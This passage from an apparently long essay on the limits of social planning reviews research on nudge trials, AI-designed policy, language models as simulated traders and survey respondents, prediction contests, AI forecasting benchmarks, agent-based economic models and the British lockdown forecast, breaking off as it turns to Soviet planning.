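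Published effects are also much larger than those governments obtain. *RCTs to Scale*, a 2022 paper by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, compared the two for nudges, which are changes such as a simpler form or a reminder letter that leave people's options unchanged. In academic journals, the average nudge raised the share of people who did the desired thing by 8.7 percentage points. The average was 1.4 points in 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government nudge teams in the United States.

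DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap between published academic trials and government trials to selective publication, which small samples make worse. Suppose a trial is so small that only an estimate of 6 percentage points or more is statistically significant, and journals print only significant results. A nudge with a true effect of 1.4 points will then be published only when chance inflates the estimate to more than four times the true effect. The government trials don't have this problem because DellaVigna and Linos had the results of all of them, including the failures.

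An effect of 1.4 percentage points still means that 14,000 more people in every million do what the nudge encourages, usually for the price of a letter. So the strong override claim, that people always undo attempts to steer them, is false for nudges. But most people in these trials did what they would have done anyway, and the results give little reason to hope that nudges can redirect a society.

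### Policies designed by a program

A team at the software company Salesforce went further and let a program design the policy. In their AI Economist, described by Stephan Zheng and colleagues in 2020, simulated workers gather materials, trade, build houses and learn by trial and error how to earn more, while a simulated planner learns which income tax rates give the best combination of equality and output. In the simulation, the planner's taxes scored 16% higher on this combination than taxes from a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When the team tried a tax schedule of this kind on people recruited online, it scored about the same as Saez's formula on that combination, but better on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to low earners. Most of the 16% advantage seems to have depended on the simulated workers.

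Raphael Koster and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind involved people much earlier in *Human-Centred Mechanism Design with Democratic AI* (2022). Four players received unequal sums of money and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then shared out according to a rule. The researchers trained a model to imitate how real people played and voted, and a second program searched for the sharing rule that would win the most votes. New players then tried this rule and one designed by humans, and the program's rule won a majority of their votes. It rewarded people for the proportion of their own money that they contributed, so a poor player who gave nearly everything did well and a rich player who held back did badly.

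Letting people vote, as here, is one way to set the weights in a planner's objective. But a majority can vote for a rule that treats a minority badly, and choosing between two ways to divide a small pot is much easier than choosing between two national budgets.

### Language models as stand-ins

If a language model could predict the results of experiments, planners could test thousands of policies without recruiting participants. For the 2024 paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Luke Hewitt and colleagues collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 measured effects and 105,165 participants, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer as the participants would. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.85. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training.

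A correlation does not show whether predicted effects are the right size, and GPT-4 tended to predict effects that were too large. It was also considerably less accurate on a set of nine megastudies. This matters because the survey experiments asked people what they thought after reading something, while planners usually care about what people do.

Planners also care about how people affect one another, and here the evidence is much worse. *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs* (2024) repeated Smith's first market with ChatGPT sessions as traders, and the market did not reach equilibrium. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeated it with three models from early 2026, running each market ten times. The table compares the models' fifth-round results with those of Smith's students. The spread is the typical distance of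 a price from $2.00, as a percentage.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Spread | Possible gains captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith's students | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |

The smallest model did best. GPT-5.4 agents kept improving their offers by one cent at a time, holding out for a better deal until the round ended without a trade. Sunder's one-line program, which had no ability to hold out, captured 99% of the possible gains from trade in a slightly different market. Struski and colleagues did not set out to test the effect of model size, and newer models may trade differently. But a planner who used these agents to test a new market would have wrongly concluded that double auctions work badly for people. A model that accurately predicts the average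 answer of people who respond separately can still predict poorly what they will do together.

### Scaling up

Experiments that treat a few people can miss what happens when a government treats everyone. Bruno Crépon and colleagues showed this in a 2013 study of job-search help for young, educated jobseekers in France. They randomly varied both who received help and what share of jobseekers in each area did. Eight months later, those who received help were more likely than the others to have a steady job. But the gain soon faded, and part of it came from displacing similar jobseekers nearby who had not received help. An ordinary trial comparing the two groups in the same town would have counted the second group's loss as part of the benefit.

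Researchers can account for displacement if they think of it in advance, but the fixed rules of an experiment are harder to account for. Smith kept supply and demand constant for several rounds so that prices had time to settle, and said that real markets seldom allow this. His students could not form a cartel, and the players in Koster's game could not hide their money or emigrate. People outside a laboratory can lobby to change a rule they dislike, and a firm that loses under a new tax may spend years finding a way round it, so a four-week programme is too short to show most of these responses.

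These experiments also provide little evidence for or against the fragility claim. Testing it would require randomly assigning many societies to more or less control, then waiting perhaps forty years for the crisis.

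## Prediction contests with large data

A forecast of a social outcome can fail because the forecaster had a poor model or too little data, or because the outcome depended on accidents that no model could have captured. Planners need to tell these cases apart, since better data won't help against accidents, and prediction contests are one way to try.

### Skill and luck

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They attribute the success of a film, a song or a social media post to a mixture of skill and luck. Skill means everything stable about the thing that helps it succeed, including how well it suits its audience. Luck means the rest. With S for success and Q for skill,

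F = E[Var(S|Q)] / Var(S) = 1 − R²

Var(S) is the variance of success, the average squared distance from the mean. Var(S|Q) is the variance of success among things of equal skill, and E averages it over all skill levels. F is therefore the share of the variance due to luck. The R² in the formula is the score of an ideal model given exact skill levels, so no real model can score higher.

Suppose half of all posts are dull and get 13.3 shares on average, while the other half are good and get 26.7. The variance in shares is 100 across all posts and 55 among posts of the same kind. A forecaster who always knows a post's kind can do no better than predict 13.3 or 26.7, which leaves 55 of the 100 unexplained. F is therefore 0.55, and her R² cannot exceed 0.45. If she scores 0.30, a better model could raise her score by at most 0.15.

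Nobody can observe Q for real posts, so she would see the 0.30 without knowing whether the cap was 0.45 or 0.95. Martin and colleagues looked for the cap by improving a real model until its score stopped rising, and by simulating a world in which they set the skill themselves.

### Shares on Twitter

The real data were 852 million Twitter posts with links, written by 51 million users in February 2015. The model learned from the first three weeks and predicted how often people would share each post from the last week, using only information available before anyone had shared it.

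Facts about the content, such as its source and topic, gave an R² below 0.05. Basic facts about the user, such as the number of followers, gave almost 0.2. Adding how often people had shared that user's earlier posts raised R² to 0.42, or 0.48 on the posts with complete data. Nothing else helped much, and past sharing alone did almost as well as all the facts together.

Martin and colleagues took this levelling-off as a sign that much of the remaining variation was luck. That seems likely, but their measures of content were crude. They used the words in each headline to sort posts into a hundred topics, whereas a current language model could read the whole article. So they showed that headline topics predict very little, which is a weaker result than showing that an article's full content predicts very little.

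In the simulation, posts spread through a network of 7 million users. Each post had a fixed infectiousness, the average number of people to whom each sharer passes it on. Martin and colleagues started the same post from the same user a thousand times to measure how much its spread varied by luck. When every post was equally infectious, a forecaster with perfect knowledge could reach an R² of about 0.93 at realistic settings. When infectiousness varied by 15% around an average of 0.2, the maximum R² fell to 0.60, even though the forecaster still knew each post's exact infectiousness. This is probably because the more infectious posts spread further and more erratically.

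Imperfect knowledge lowers the score further. With an infectiousness of 0.3, R² fell from 0.8 to below 0.6 when the typical error in the forecaster's estimate grew from 20% to 30%. These limits depend on a very simplified picture of how people share things, but they make the real model's R² of 0.48 look less like a failure.

### Averages and single cases

An earlier Twitter study, by Eytan Bakshy and colleagues in 2011, reached an R² of only about 0.34 on single posts. Yet when the researchers compared average predictions with average outcomes, R² was about 0.98. Both figures can be true of the same model. Imagine sorting the posts into batches of a hundred that all have the same forecast. Averaging over a hundred posts divides the variance due to luck by a hundred, from 0.66 of the total to 0.0066, and leaves the 0.34 alone. The R² for the batches is then

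0.34 / (0.34 + 0.0066) ≈ 0.98

This model is therefore reliable for an advertiser who pays for ten thousand posts, but not for one who needs a particular post to succeed. The arithmetic assumes that luck affects each post independently. If one event affects a whole batch, as when a bank failure spreads to its lenders, averaging doesn't remove its effect.

### Grades at fifteen

Planners who assign social workers or school places need forecasts about individuals. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, which drew on a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. In the challenge, 160 teams used 12,942 facts about each child's life from birth to age 9 to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, hardship at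 home and eviction.

The best R² was about 0.2 for grades and hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. These scores were only slightly better than a simple benchmark that used four variables picked by an expert.

A low R² can hide a useful forecast when the outcome is rare. About 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose a model could identify one family in eight as having a 20% risk of eviction, while the rest had a 4% risk. A housing charity would find this useful, since the risk in the smaller group is five times as high. But the model's R² would be only 0.05, because most families keep their homes even in the high-risk group. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that scores for different yes-or-no outcomes are also hard to compare, because some outcomes are much rarer than others.

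To find out why the predictions had failed, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They deliberately included many families for whom the best model's prediction of the child's grades was far off. Bella had a happy childhood but struggled at school after her father died and her mother became depressed. Charles, who attended an online school, spent one term in the basement playing video games. His average was 1.75 out of 4, compared with a predicted 3.15, and his grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school every morning.

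Lundberg and colleagues divide the squared error of a forecast into two parts. Irreducible error is the variation among children who look identical in the data, and learning error is the distance between the forecast and the true average for such children. Adding more cases reduces only learning error. Adding more facts about each child reduces irreducible error but can increase learning error, because the number of possible combinations of facts grows quickly. With 12,942 yes-or-no facts, there would be 2 to the power of 12,942 kinds of child, far more than all the people who have ever lived.

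"Irreducible" is a slightly misleading word, since the error is irreducible only for a given set of facts and a given date. Nobody could have known when Bella was 9 that her father would die, but a school that kept in touch with the family would have known it by the time her grades fell. The families' stories are also weak evidence about causes. Although the interviewer didn't know the child's grades, the families did, and most people can find a reason for how their lives turned out. Many other children lose a parent without their grades falling.

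### Births in the Netherlands

The Challenge teams may have had too few children to learn from. In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) were able to test this with a contest on one of the richest collections of social data in the world. Teams had to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023, using data up to 2020. Some teams used official registers of the whole population, which cover taxes, jobs, schooling, housing and family ties, in most cases since the mid-1990s. Other teams had only a survey.

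The organisers scored the models by F1, which combines the share of actual parents that a model identifies with the share of its predicted parents who really have a child. A perfect model scores 1.

| Data | People to learn from | Actual parents found | Predicted parents who had a child | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registers | 4 million | 64% | 55% | 0.59 |
| Survey | 987 | 66% | 91% | 0.76 |

The survey model scored higher partly because more of its respondents had children, which makes a high F1 score easier to reach. Adjusted for this, its score was 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. When both models made predictions for the same people, the survey model's errors were smaller.

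Much of the survey's advantage came from asking people whether they planned to have a child, and when. A forecast from that answer alone scored 0.64, and most of the submitted models did no better. This is good evidence for Hayek's view that some useful knowledge stays with the person concerned. It also shows that a planner can sometimes get that knowledge by asking, though the Dutch respondents had no reason to lie. If the state gave larger flats to couples who planned a baby, the answers would soon become less reliable.

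Sivak and colleagues also estimated the highest score a model could reach, by simulating couples for whom only the chances of conception, miscarriage and failed contraception were uncertain. Depending on how many births they attributed to failed contraception, a perfect forecaster would score between 0.86 and 0.94 on the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 on the registers. The real models scored well below these ranges. Data on more people would hardly have helped, since the register model improved little beyond 100,000 cases. Newer methods didn't help either. A language model and a network designed for life histories both scored 0.57, while ordinary decision trees scored 0.59. The top five register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child.

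The missing information might be about health or relationships, but part of the gap is probably due to additional luck. Sivak and colleagues think the true cap is lower than the simulated one, because in the simulation couples never change their minds or split up, but the contest can't show how much lower. A ministry with these data could still plan the number of maternity beds far more reliably than it could identify future parents.

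### Experts on politics and society

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over about two decades. In 2005 he reported that the experts did little better than chance and that simple rules, such as extending a recent trend, did better than most of them. In a later tournament, which an American intelligence agency funded between 2011 and 2015, some volunteers, whom he called superforecasters, stayed well ahead of the others year after year. But most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, and Tetlock wrote that in his earlier data expert accuracy had fallen towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead.

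In 2020 the Forecasting Collaborative, a large group led by the psychologist Igor Grossmann, asked teams of social scientists to predict month by month how life satisfaction, political polarisation, racial and gender bias and the mood on social media would change in the United States over the next year. The group reported in 2023 that the 86 teams in the first round were on average no more accurate than simple statistical models or a sample of the public. Teams did better if they knew the subject, started from past data and used simple models.

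The year they had to predict included a pandemic, mass protests and a presidential election, so it may have been unusually hard to forecast. Governments would most want forecasts for years like that. Polarisation and life satisfaction also usually change slowly, which makes a forecast of "no change" hard to beat.

### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have now caught up with the best human forecasters on many questions. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. For each question, it takes the probability that each team gave to what then happened and computes 100 × ln(bots ÷ professionals). If the professionals gave 50%, a score of −20 means that the bots gave about 41%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the average scores:

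| Season | Bots against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap, 50% against 49.9%, could easily be chance (p = 0.935). The professionals still did better individually, with four of them ahead of every bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in August in the separate Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. A year earlier he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best humans.

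Metaculus questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or what petrol will cost next month, have clear answers within a few months, and there is usually public information about them. The results therefore don't cover forecasts of a pension system thirty years ahead or of a small town that nobody writes about. The score also only compares teams, so two teams can be level because both forecast well or because both forecast badly.

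The evidence from another benchmark, ForecastBench, is more disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The institute noted that it had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had extrapolated from there. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, objected in *Not So Fast* that many of the questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, could be answered with just a database. It also suspected that some systems were largely copying the betting-market prices they could see.

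*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) checked whether the 527 forecasters on the benchmark improved on the market prices they had been given. Among those with enough answers to judge, 442 did worse than the market price, and none clearly beat it, including the human superforecasters. As Hayek would have expected, a price that pools what many bettors know is hard to improve on, and a planner who relies on such forecasts still depends on other people's betting.

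Forecasters have done worst on AI itself. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics, within the year. He counts this among their failures. One miss could be bad luck, but he also reports that forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. Popper's argument about future knowledge suggests that AI progress would be hard to forecast, but it doesn't explain why the errors all go in the same direction.

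### The comparison with weather

Weather forecasters have made the kind of progress that social forecasters hope for. The meteorologist Peter Bauer and colleagues estimated in 2015 that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had been improving by about a day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. Satellites, faster computers and better methods of estimating the current state of the atmosphere all contributed. Martin and colleagues accept this as proof that people can make useful predictions about extremely complex systems.

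Meteorologists can also estimate how much further forecasts can improve. Small errors in the starting measurements grow until, after about two weeks, the forecast is no better than the average for the season. In 2019 Fuqing Zhang and colleagues calculated that measurements ten times as accurate would extend this limit by up to five days. This is roughly what we would expect if errors double every day and a half, since a tenfold increase takes 3.3 doublings.

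Weather forecasters start from established equations of motion, and a storm doesn't change course because of a forecast. Social forecasters have no such equations, and in the Dutch contest, increasing the data from 100,000 people to 4 million improved predictions very little. AI forecasters have recently been catching up with people on questions a few months ahead, but this doesn't show that anyone can now forecast further into the future. To show that, researchers would have to score forecasts on similar questions at one month, one year and five years, and repeat this for a decade or more, as weather services do.

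### Sornette's defence

In *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, the physicist Didier Sornette (2008) disputes the claim that the only way to learn what a complex system will do is to let it run. Mathematicians have proved this for some cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change colour according to their neighbours' colours. But Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks, ignored most of the detail inside each block, and found that the blocks often followed simpler, predictable rules. Physicists do much the same when they describe a gas by its temperature and pressure.

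Sornette writes that people don't need to know when they will next drive to a shop, but do want to foresee the big turning points in "health, love and work". He also thinks that crashes and other sudden transitions have their own causes, which leave warning signs. In simulated markets he finds "pockets of predictability", short periods when so many traders follow the same strategy that their next move no longer depends on recent events.

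The argument about blocks is convincing, and it supports both Hayek's pattern predictions and the 0.98 that Bakshy's group found for averages. It is less convincing for turning points. Births, evictions and failed school years are the sort of event that Sornette wants to foresee, and the contests show that these are hard to predict for one person. They are big events in a life, but they aren't averages over many small ones. As for crashes, Sornette mentions published predictions made in advance, but a few successes can't establish accuracy unless we also know how many warnings were false.

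Colbaugh and Glass (2009) suggest a more modest approach in *Predictive Analysis for Social Processes I*. They think forecasters of fads and protests have studied the options too closely and the social process too little. When people join because others have joined, early signs of who is influencing whom may predict more than the merits of the cause. Martin and colleagues call forecasting from early results "peeking", and agree that it works better. But while a film's opening weekend is a good guide to its total sales, it doesn't help anybody make a popular film.

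### Forecasting and intervening

A planner needs to know what will happen if she acts, and an accurate forecaster may not be able to tell her. Suppose a city has equal numbers of good and bad years. Without extra police, crime would be 100 in a bad year and 60 in a good one, and hiring extra police cuts it by 10. The city hires them in four out of five bad years and one out of five good years. Crime then averages 82 in years with extra police and 68 in years without. A forecaster who gave the mayor these two figures would be right, but if the mayor stopped hiring because of them, crime would rise.

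Alexander distinguishes the conditional answer a forecaster gives from the causal answer the mayor needs. About a year before he wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to thought the systems had improved since then but still trailed the best humans. A forecaster can get closer to a causal answer by adding variables. For example, comparing bad years only with other bad years gives 90 against 100, which is the true effect. Ten yes-or-no variables produce 1,024 combinations, too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a program. The method fails if the mayor acts on something that nobody recorded.

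People have some skill at predicting the effects of interventions. In *Can large language models help predict results*, researchers' forecasts of the effects in a behavioural study had an average correlation of 0.61 with the observed effects, compared with 0.38 for participants from a university.

A planner can also know the effect of a policy without forecasting how individuals will behave. The text messages to Walmart customers raised vaccination rates, although nobody could have said which customers would respond. Lundberg and colleagues advise officials to worry less about how accurate predictions are and more about whether decisions based on them improve people's lives. For that purpose, a randomised trial of a tutoring scheme is more useful than a better forecast of every pupil's grades.

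Researchers can't run such a trial on an election or a war, so the Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI forecasters on *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which players build civilisations. Its researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to measure that decision's effect, which they compare with the forecast.

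## Simulated societies and digital twins

Researchers cannot rerun a country's history. The nearest substitute is an agent-based model, a simulated society whose members follow rules the researchers have written. How much researchers can learn from it about a real country depends on how closely that country's people behave like the simulated ones, which is hard to check.

### A street of twelve households

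Around 1970, the economist Thomas Schelling built one of the first agent-based models by moving coins on a board. He wanted to know how strongly people must prefer neighbours like themselves before a town becomes segregated.

A version with a single street is small enough to run by hand. Twelve households of two kinds, A and B, live in a row. A household is content if at least one next-door neighbour is of its own kind. The first discontented household from the left moves to the nearest place where it would be content, and the others shift along. Then the check starts again.

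| Moves made | The street |
|---|---|
| 0 | A B A B A B A B A B A B |
| 1 | B A A B A B A B A B A B |
| 2 | A A B B A B A B A B A B |
| 3 | A A B B B A A B A B A B |
| 4 | A A B B B A A A B B A B |
| 5 | A A B B B A A A A B B B |

After five moves everyone is content, and 8 of the 11 pairs of next-door neighbours are alike, up from none at the start. No household wanted this much separation, and a street of alternating pairs (A A B B A A B B A A B B) would have satisfied everyone with only 6 like pairs. The street did not settle into that pattern because each mover considers only its own new address.

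Researchers check a model like this by running it many times with random starting points, different orders of moving, and stronger or weaker preferences. On larger boards, the separation persists across a wide range of mild preferences. Mild preferences are therefore enough to separate a town, but this doesn't explain why any actual town is segregated, because landlords who turn away tenants and banks that refuse loans can produce the same pattern.

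### Twins of cities and economies

Larger social simulations use data about real populations. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (Helbing and Balietti, 2010) describes simulations of travel throughout Dallas and Portland, and a later one of Switzerland's 7.5 million inhabitants, based on travel diaries.

A digital twin is a model of one particular thing, such as an engine, a city or an economy. Its operators keep correcting it with measurements from the original. A planner with a twin of her city could close a bridge in the twin before closing the real one. The live measurements show where the traffic is now, but the twin's prediction of how drivers will react depends on the rules in the model. She needs evidence from earlier closures to get those rules right.

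The most ambitious proposal of this kind was the physicist Dirk Helbing's *FuturICT* (2011). A worldwide network of sensors would supply data to a "Living Earth Simulator", which governments and citizens could use to test policies in advance. The project competed for up to €1 billion of European research money over ten years, but in 2013 the European Commission chose two other projects.

Helbing distinguished forecasting when something will happen from modelling the conditions under which it is likely to happen, and he did not promise long-term forecasts or a copy of every person on Earth. A regulator with a list of interbank loans can work out how far one bank's failure would spread, but not when a bank will fail. A model can therefore be useful even if it cannot forecast. But conditional statements can also be wrong, and they are harder to check than forecasts because the condition may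 never arise.

Helbing expected the project to reduce the cost of problems such as crime, financial crises and congestion by 10% to 30%. He based this on earlier successes in managing complex systems but showed no calculation, so the figure is largely speculative. He also opposed central planning because he thought nobody could manage strongly connected systems well from the top. He preferred local control, such as traffic lights that respond to approaching cars and coordinate with the next junction.

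### Austria in a computer

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the economist Duncan Foley suggested in 2009 that an agent-based model might one day make useful forecasts of a real economy, though they compared the work involved to climate modelling. Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023) attempted this for Austria in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*. Their model simulates firms in 62 industries and about 8.9 million people. Official statistics supply the tax rates, the size of each industry and what each one buys from the others. The simulated people and firms follow rules of thumb and predict growth and inflation from the most recent figures.

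Poledna and colleagues started the model from the state of Austria in each of 39 quarters from 2010 to 2019, ran it 500 times from each, and averaged the runs. The table shows the typical error in forecasts of Austria's total output, roughly in per cent, calculated from the comparisons they report.

| Model | 1 quarter ahead | 1 year | 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth predicted from last quarter's growth alone | 0.52 | 1.26 | 2.89 |
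| Eight statistical series that predict one another | 0.45 | 1.78 | 5.83 |
| The same series, with long-run links between them | 0.40 | 0.77 | 2.06 |
| Standard central-bank model (DSGE) | 0.51 | 1.36 | 2.78 |
| Agent-based model | 0.51 | 1.33 | 2.97 |

The agent-based model halved the three-year error of the plain eight-series model, but so did a single-equation rule. Most of the differences could be due to chance. Poledna and colleagues claim only that their model can compete with the standard ones, and the table supports this.

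The reason for the extra work is that the single equation has no industries or tax rates, so it can't be used to test a tax on one industry. However, the agent-based model's detailed forecasts are less reliable than its forecast of the total. For real estate, its three-year errors were 3.7 times those of a simple statistical model. The test was also easier than real forecasting because it used revised data. Austria publishes its tables of what industries buy from one another four to five years late.

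*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024), which Farmer co-wrote, extends the Austrian model to 38 countries and adds housing markets. It argues that economic simulations have progressed from reproducing the general pattern of booms and slumps to forecasting actual figures. For Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but neither model predicted investment well.

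### The British lockdown

Farmer was also part of a group that forecast the effect of Britain's first pandemic lockdown on output. The group's paper *Production networks and epidemic spreading*, released in May 2020, predicted that second-quarter output would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate was 22.1%. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median forecast by other institutions and firms that May was a fall of 16.6%, and that the Bank of England forecast a fall of 30%.

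Their model is simpler than the Austrian one, with one firm for each of 55 industries and a single household. Each simulated day, the firms hire or fire, place orders, produce what their workers and stocks allow, and share out anything scarce among their customers. The hard part was deciding what happens when a supplier closes. Official tables show the steel industry buying from restaurants, presumably for canteens and entertaining clients. Closing restaurants would stop steel production if the model treated every input as essential, but if it let inputs replace one another freely, a steelworks could run on restaurant meals instead of iron. So the group had industry analysts rate whether each industry could keep going for two months without each of its inputs.

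Pichler and colleagues later reran the model under 30 combinations of assumptions. In 28 of them, the error in total output was within about 10 percentage points either way. In the other two, the simulated economy shrank by about half. The original forecast was among the best, partly because its estimates of which workplaces would close, which drew on an Italian list of essential industries, happened to suit Britain. The researchers chose not to tune the model for a closer fit because they had only one lockdown to fit it to.

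The forecasts for separate industries were less accurate, with an average error of 13.5 percentage points. In the version studied most closely, car makers kept producing at 63% of their normal level and airlines at about 50%, while the true figures were just over 20% and 3%. The total was accurate partly because errors in different industries offset one another.

### Language models as the agents

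Since 2023 many researchers have replaced the written rules with a language model instructed to act as a particular person. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) mentions a simulation of a basic income with more than 10,000 agents, and *S²-MAS* (2026) comes with 500 million personas. Adding agents doesn't correct the bias if the model makes every agent too favourable to a policy.

The most careful comparison with real people is by Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, which they revised in November 2026. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. The participants also filled in surveys, played games for money, and repeated these two weeks later. The researchers then had a language model answer as each person. On a standard survey of attitudes, the share of answers it got right depended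 on what it knew:

| Method | Answers right |
|---|---|
| Give everyone the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model told age, sex, race, politics and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Model given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Giving the model a person's demographics improved its accuracy by about one percentage point. Giving it the interview and surveys closed two-thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching how consistently people repeated their own answers. But the interview and surveys didn't help with the games for money, where the model did no better than predicting the average choice every time. Its simulated people chose too much like textbook profit-seekers, which is a serious fault in a model used to test a tax.

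Other attempts to copy individuals did worse. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports on 19 studies that gave a model each person's answers to over 500 questions. Across 164 new outcomes, the average correlation between a person and their twin was 0.20, or about 4% of the variance explained. Newer models may do better, and the questions were less familiar than those in Park's survey.

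Simulated populations also have too little variety. In Park and colleagues' study, answers based on demographics varied only 70% as much as real ones, and using the interviews and surveys raised this to 87%. A simulation can also match the totals but get the individuals wrong. Suppose half of a population says yes to each of two questions, and nearly everyone gives the same answer to both. A program that draws each answer at random will get both totals right, but half of its people will hold a combination of views that hardly anyone holds. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested for this by measuring how far real people are from the nearest simulated person, compared with the nearest other real person. A score of 1 means the simulation is as good as a second human sample. On a survey of American values, six language models scored between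 1.20 and 1.28. Drawing every answer at random scored 1.16, and a simple statistical model that links pairs of questions scored 1.04. These two statistical methods had an advantage because the researchers had fitted them to the same people they had to match. Stronger language models scored closer to the random draws, but none beat the model that links pairs of questions.

Planners care more about the effects of an intervention than about people's existing opinions. GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments correlated strongly with the real effects. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) compared those predictions with a forecast of zero effect in every case, counting a prediction as a match if it was reliably within 0.2 standard deviations of the human result. GPT-4 matched 58 of the 156 effects that the original researchers had hypothesised,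 while the zero forecast matched 72 because many of the effects were tiny. GPT-4 did match 16 effects that the zero forecast missed, about ten times as many as random noise would produce, so its predictions contained some real information about the effects.

Simulated effects can be much larger or smaller than real ones. In five experiments, Park and colleagues' best simulations exaggerated the effect by a median factor of 4.9. Shao and colleagues used simulated people to recreate experiments that told participants how many others support action on climate change. Real participants' beliefs about others shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, while simulated participants' beliefs shifted by 0.065.

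The direction of an effect is easier to predict. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated groups discussing a foreign-policy crisis, and the treatment effects had the same direction as in human groups in five of six comparisons. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 11% of the time. The experiments also tested well-known biases, such as taking more risks to avoid losses, which a model could have learned from its training data. The paper's recommendation to use such simulations to choose which treatments to test on people seems about right.

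### Many models, one past

Critics object that a model with enough adjustable parts can reproduce any history, so its fit to the past proves little. Suppose instead that the households in the street don't care who lives next door, but a landlord moves any household that has no neighbour of its own kind, by the same rule as before. The street goes through the same five moves. A law against such landlords would stop the sorting in this version and do nothing in the first, even though both versions leave identical records of who lived where.

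Poledna and colleagues reply that modellers should test a model against data they did not use to build it. Such tests expose models that fit accidents of the past, because those accidents don't repeat. But the tests take a long time to show which of several good models is better. Ten years of quarterly figures contain only three separate three-year periods, which is one reason five very different models of Austria performed so similarly.

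Collecting more data under the old rules wouldn't distinguish the two streets either. The rules would have to change. Lucas's warning about patterns estimated under an earlier policy applies to simulations too. A researcher can also check the parts of a model instead of its totals. In the street, she could ask the households why they moved. Pichler's group did something similar when it consulted industry analysts.

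### Trying a plan on several models

Helbing and Balietti recommend running several models built on different assumptions about the world to find out how much the results depend on those assumptions. A planner who can't tell which model is right can still test a plan on all of them, and a plan that works in only one is fragile.

Pichler and colleagues cut the capacity of one industry at a time in their model. In one version, an 80% cut to the repair and installation industry, which is less than half a per cent of the economy, reduced total output by about half within a month. The same cut to "other services", which are 3% of the economy, reduced output by only 6%. In the version where inputs can replace one another freely, such cuts reduced output much less. The 50% figure may be quite wrong, but it would still give a minister good reason to consult some factories before closing the repair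 shops.

The simulation would not have predicted that the car plants were about to close. Pichler and colleagues suspect that many closed voluntarily to protect their workers. The model did not include that motive, so its simulated car makers would have stayed open in every run.

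## Case histories of states that planned

Governments in the Soviet Union, Chile and China planned for real people, and historians can now compare what the planners expected with what people did. Unlike simulated car makers, which do what the programmer wrote, managers of real factories have careers to protect and can lie.

### Soviet planning

Gregory writes in *The Dictator's Orders* that the Soviet leadership built its planned economy by trial and error, without a theoretical blueprint. By the mid-1930s the state owned nearly everything, and the planning commission, Gosplan, matched supplies to uses through material balances.

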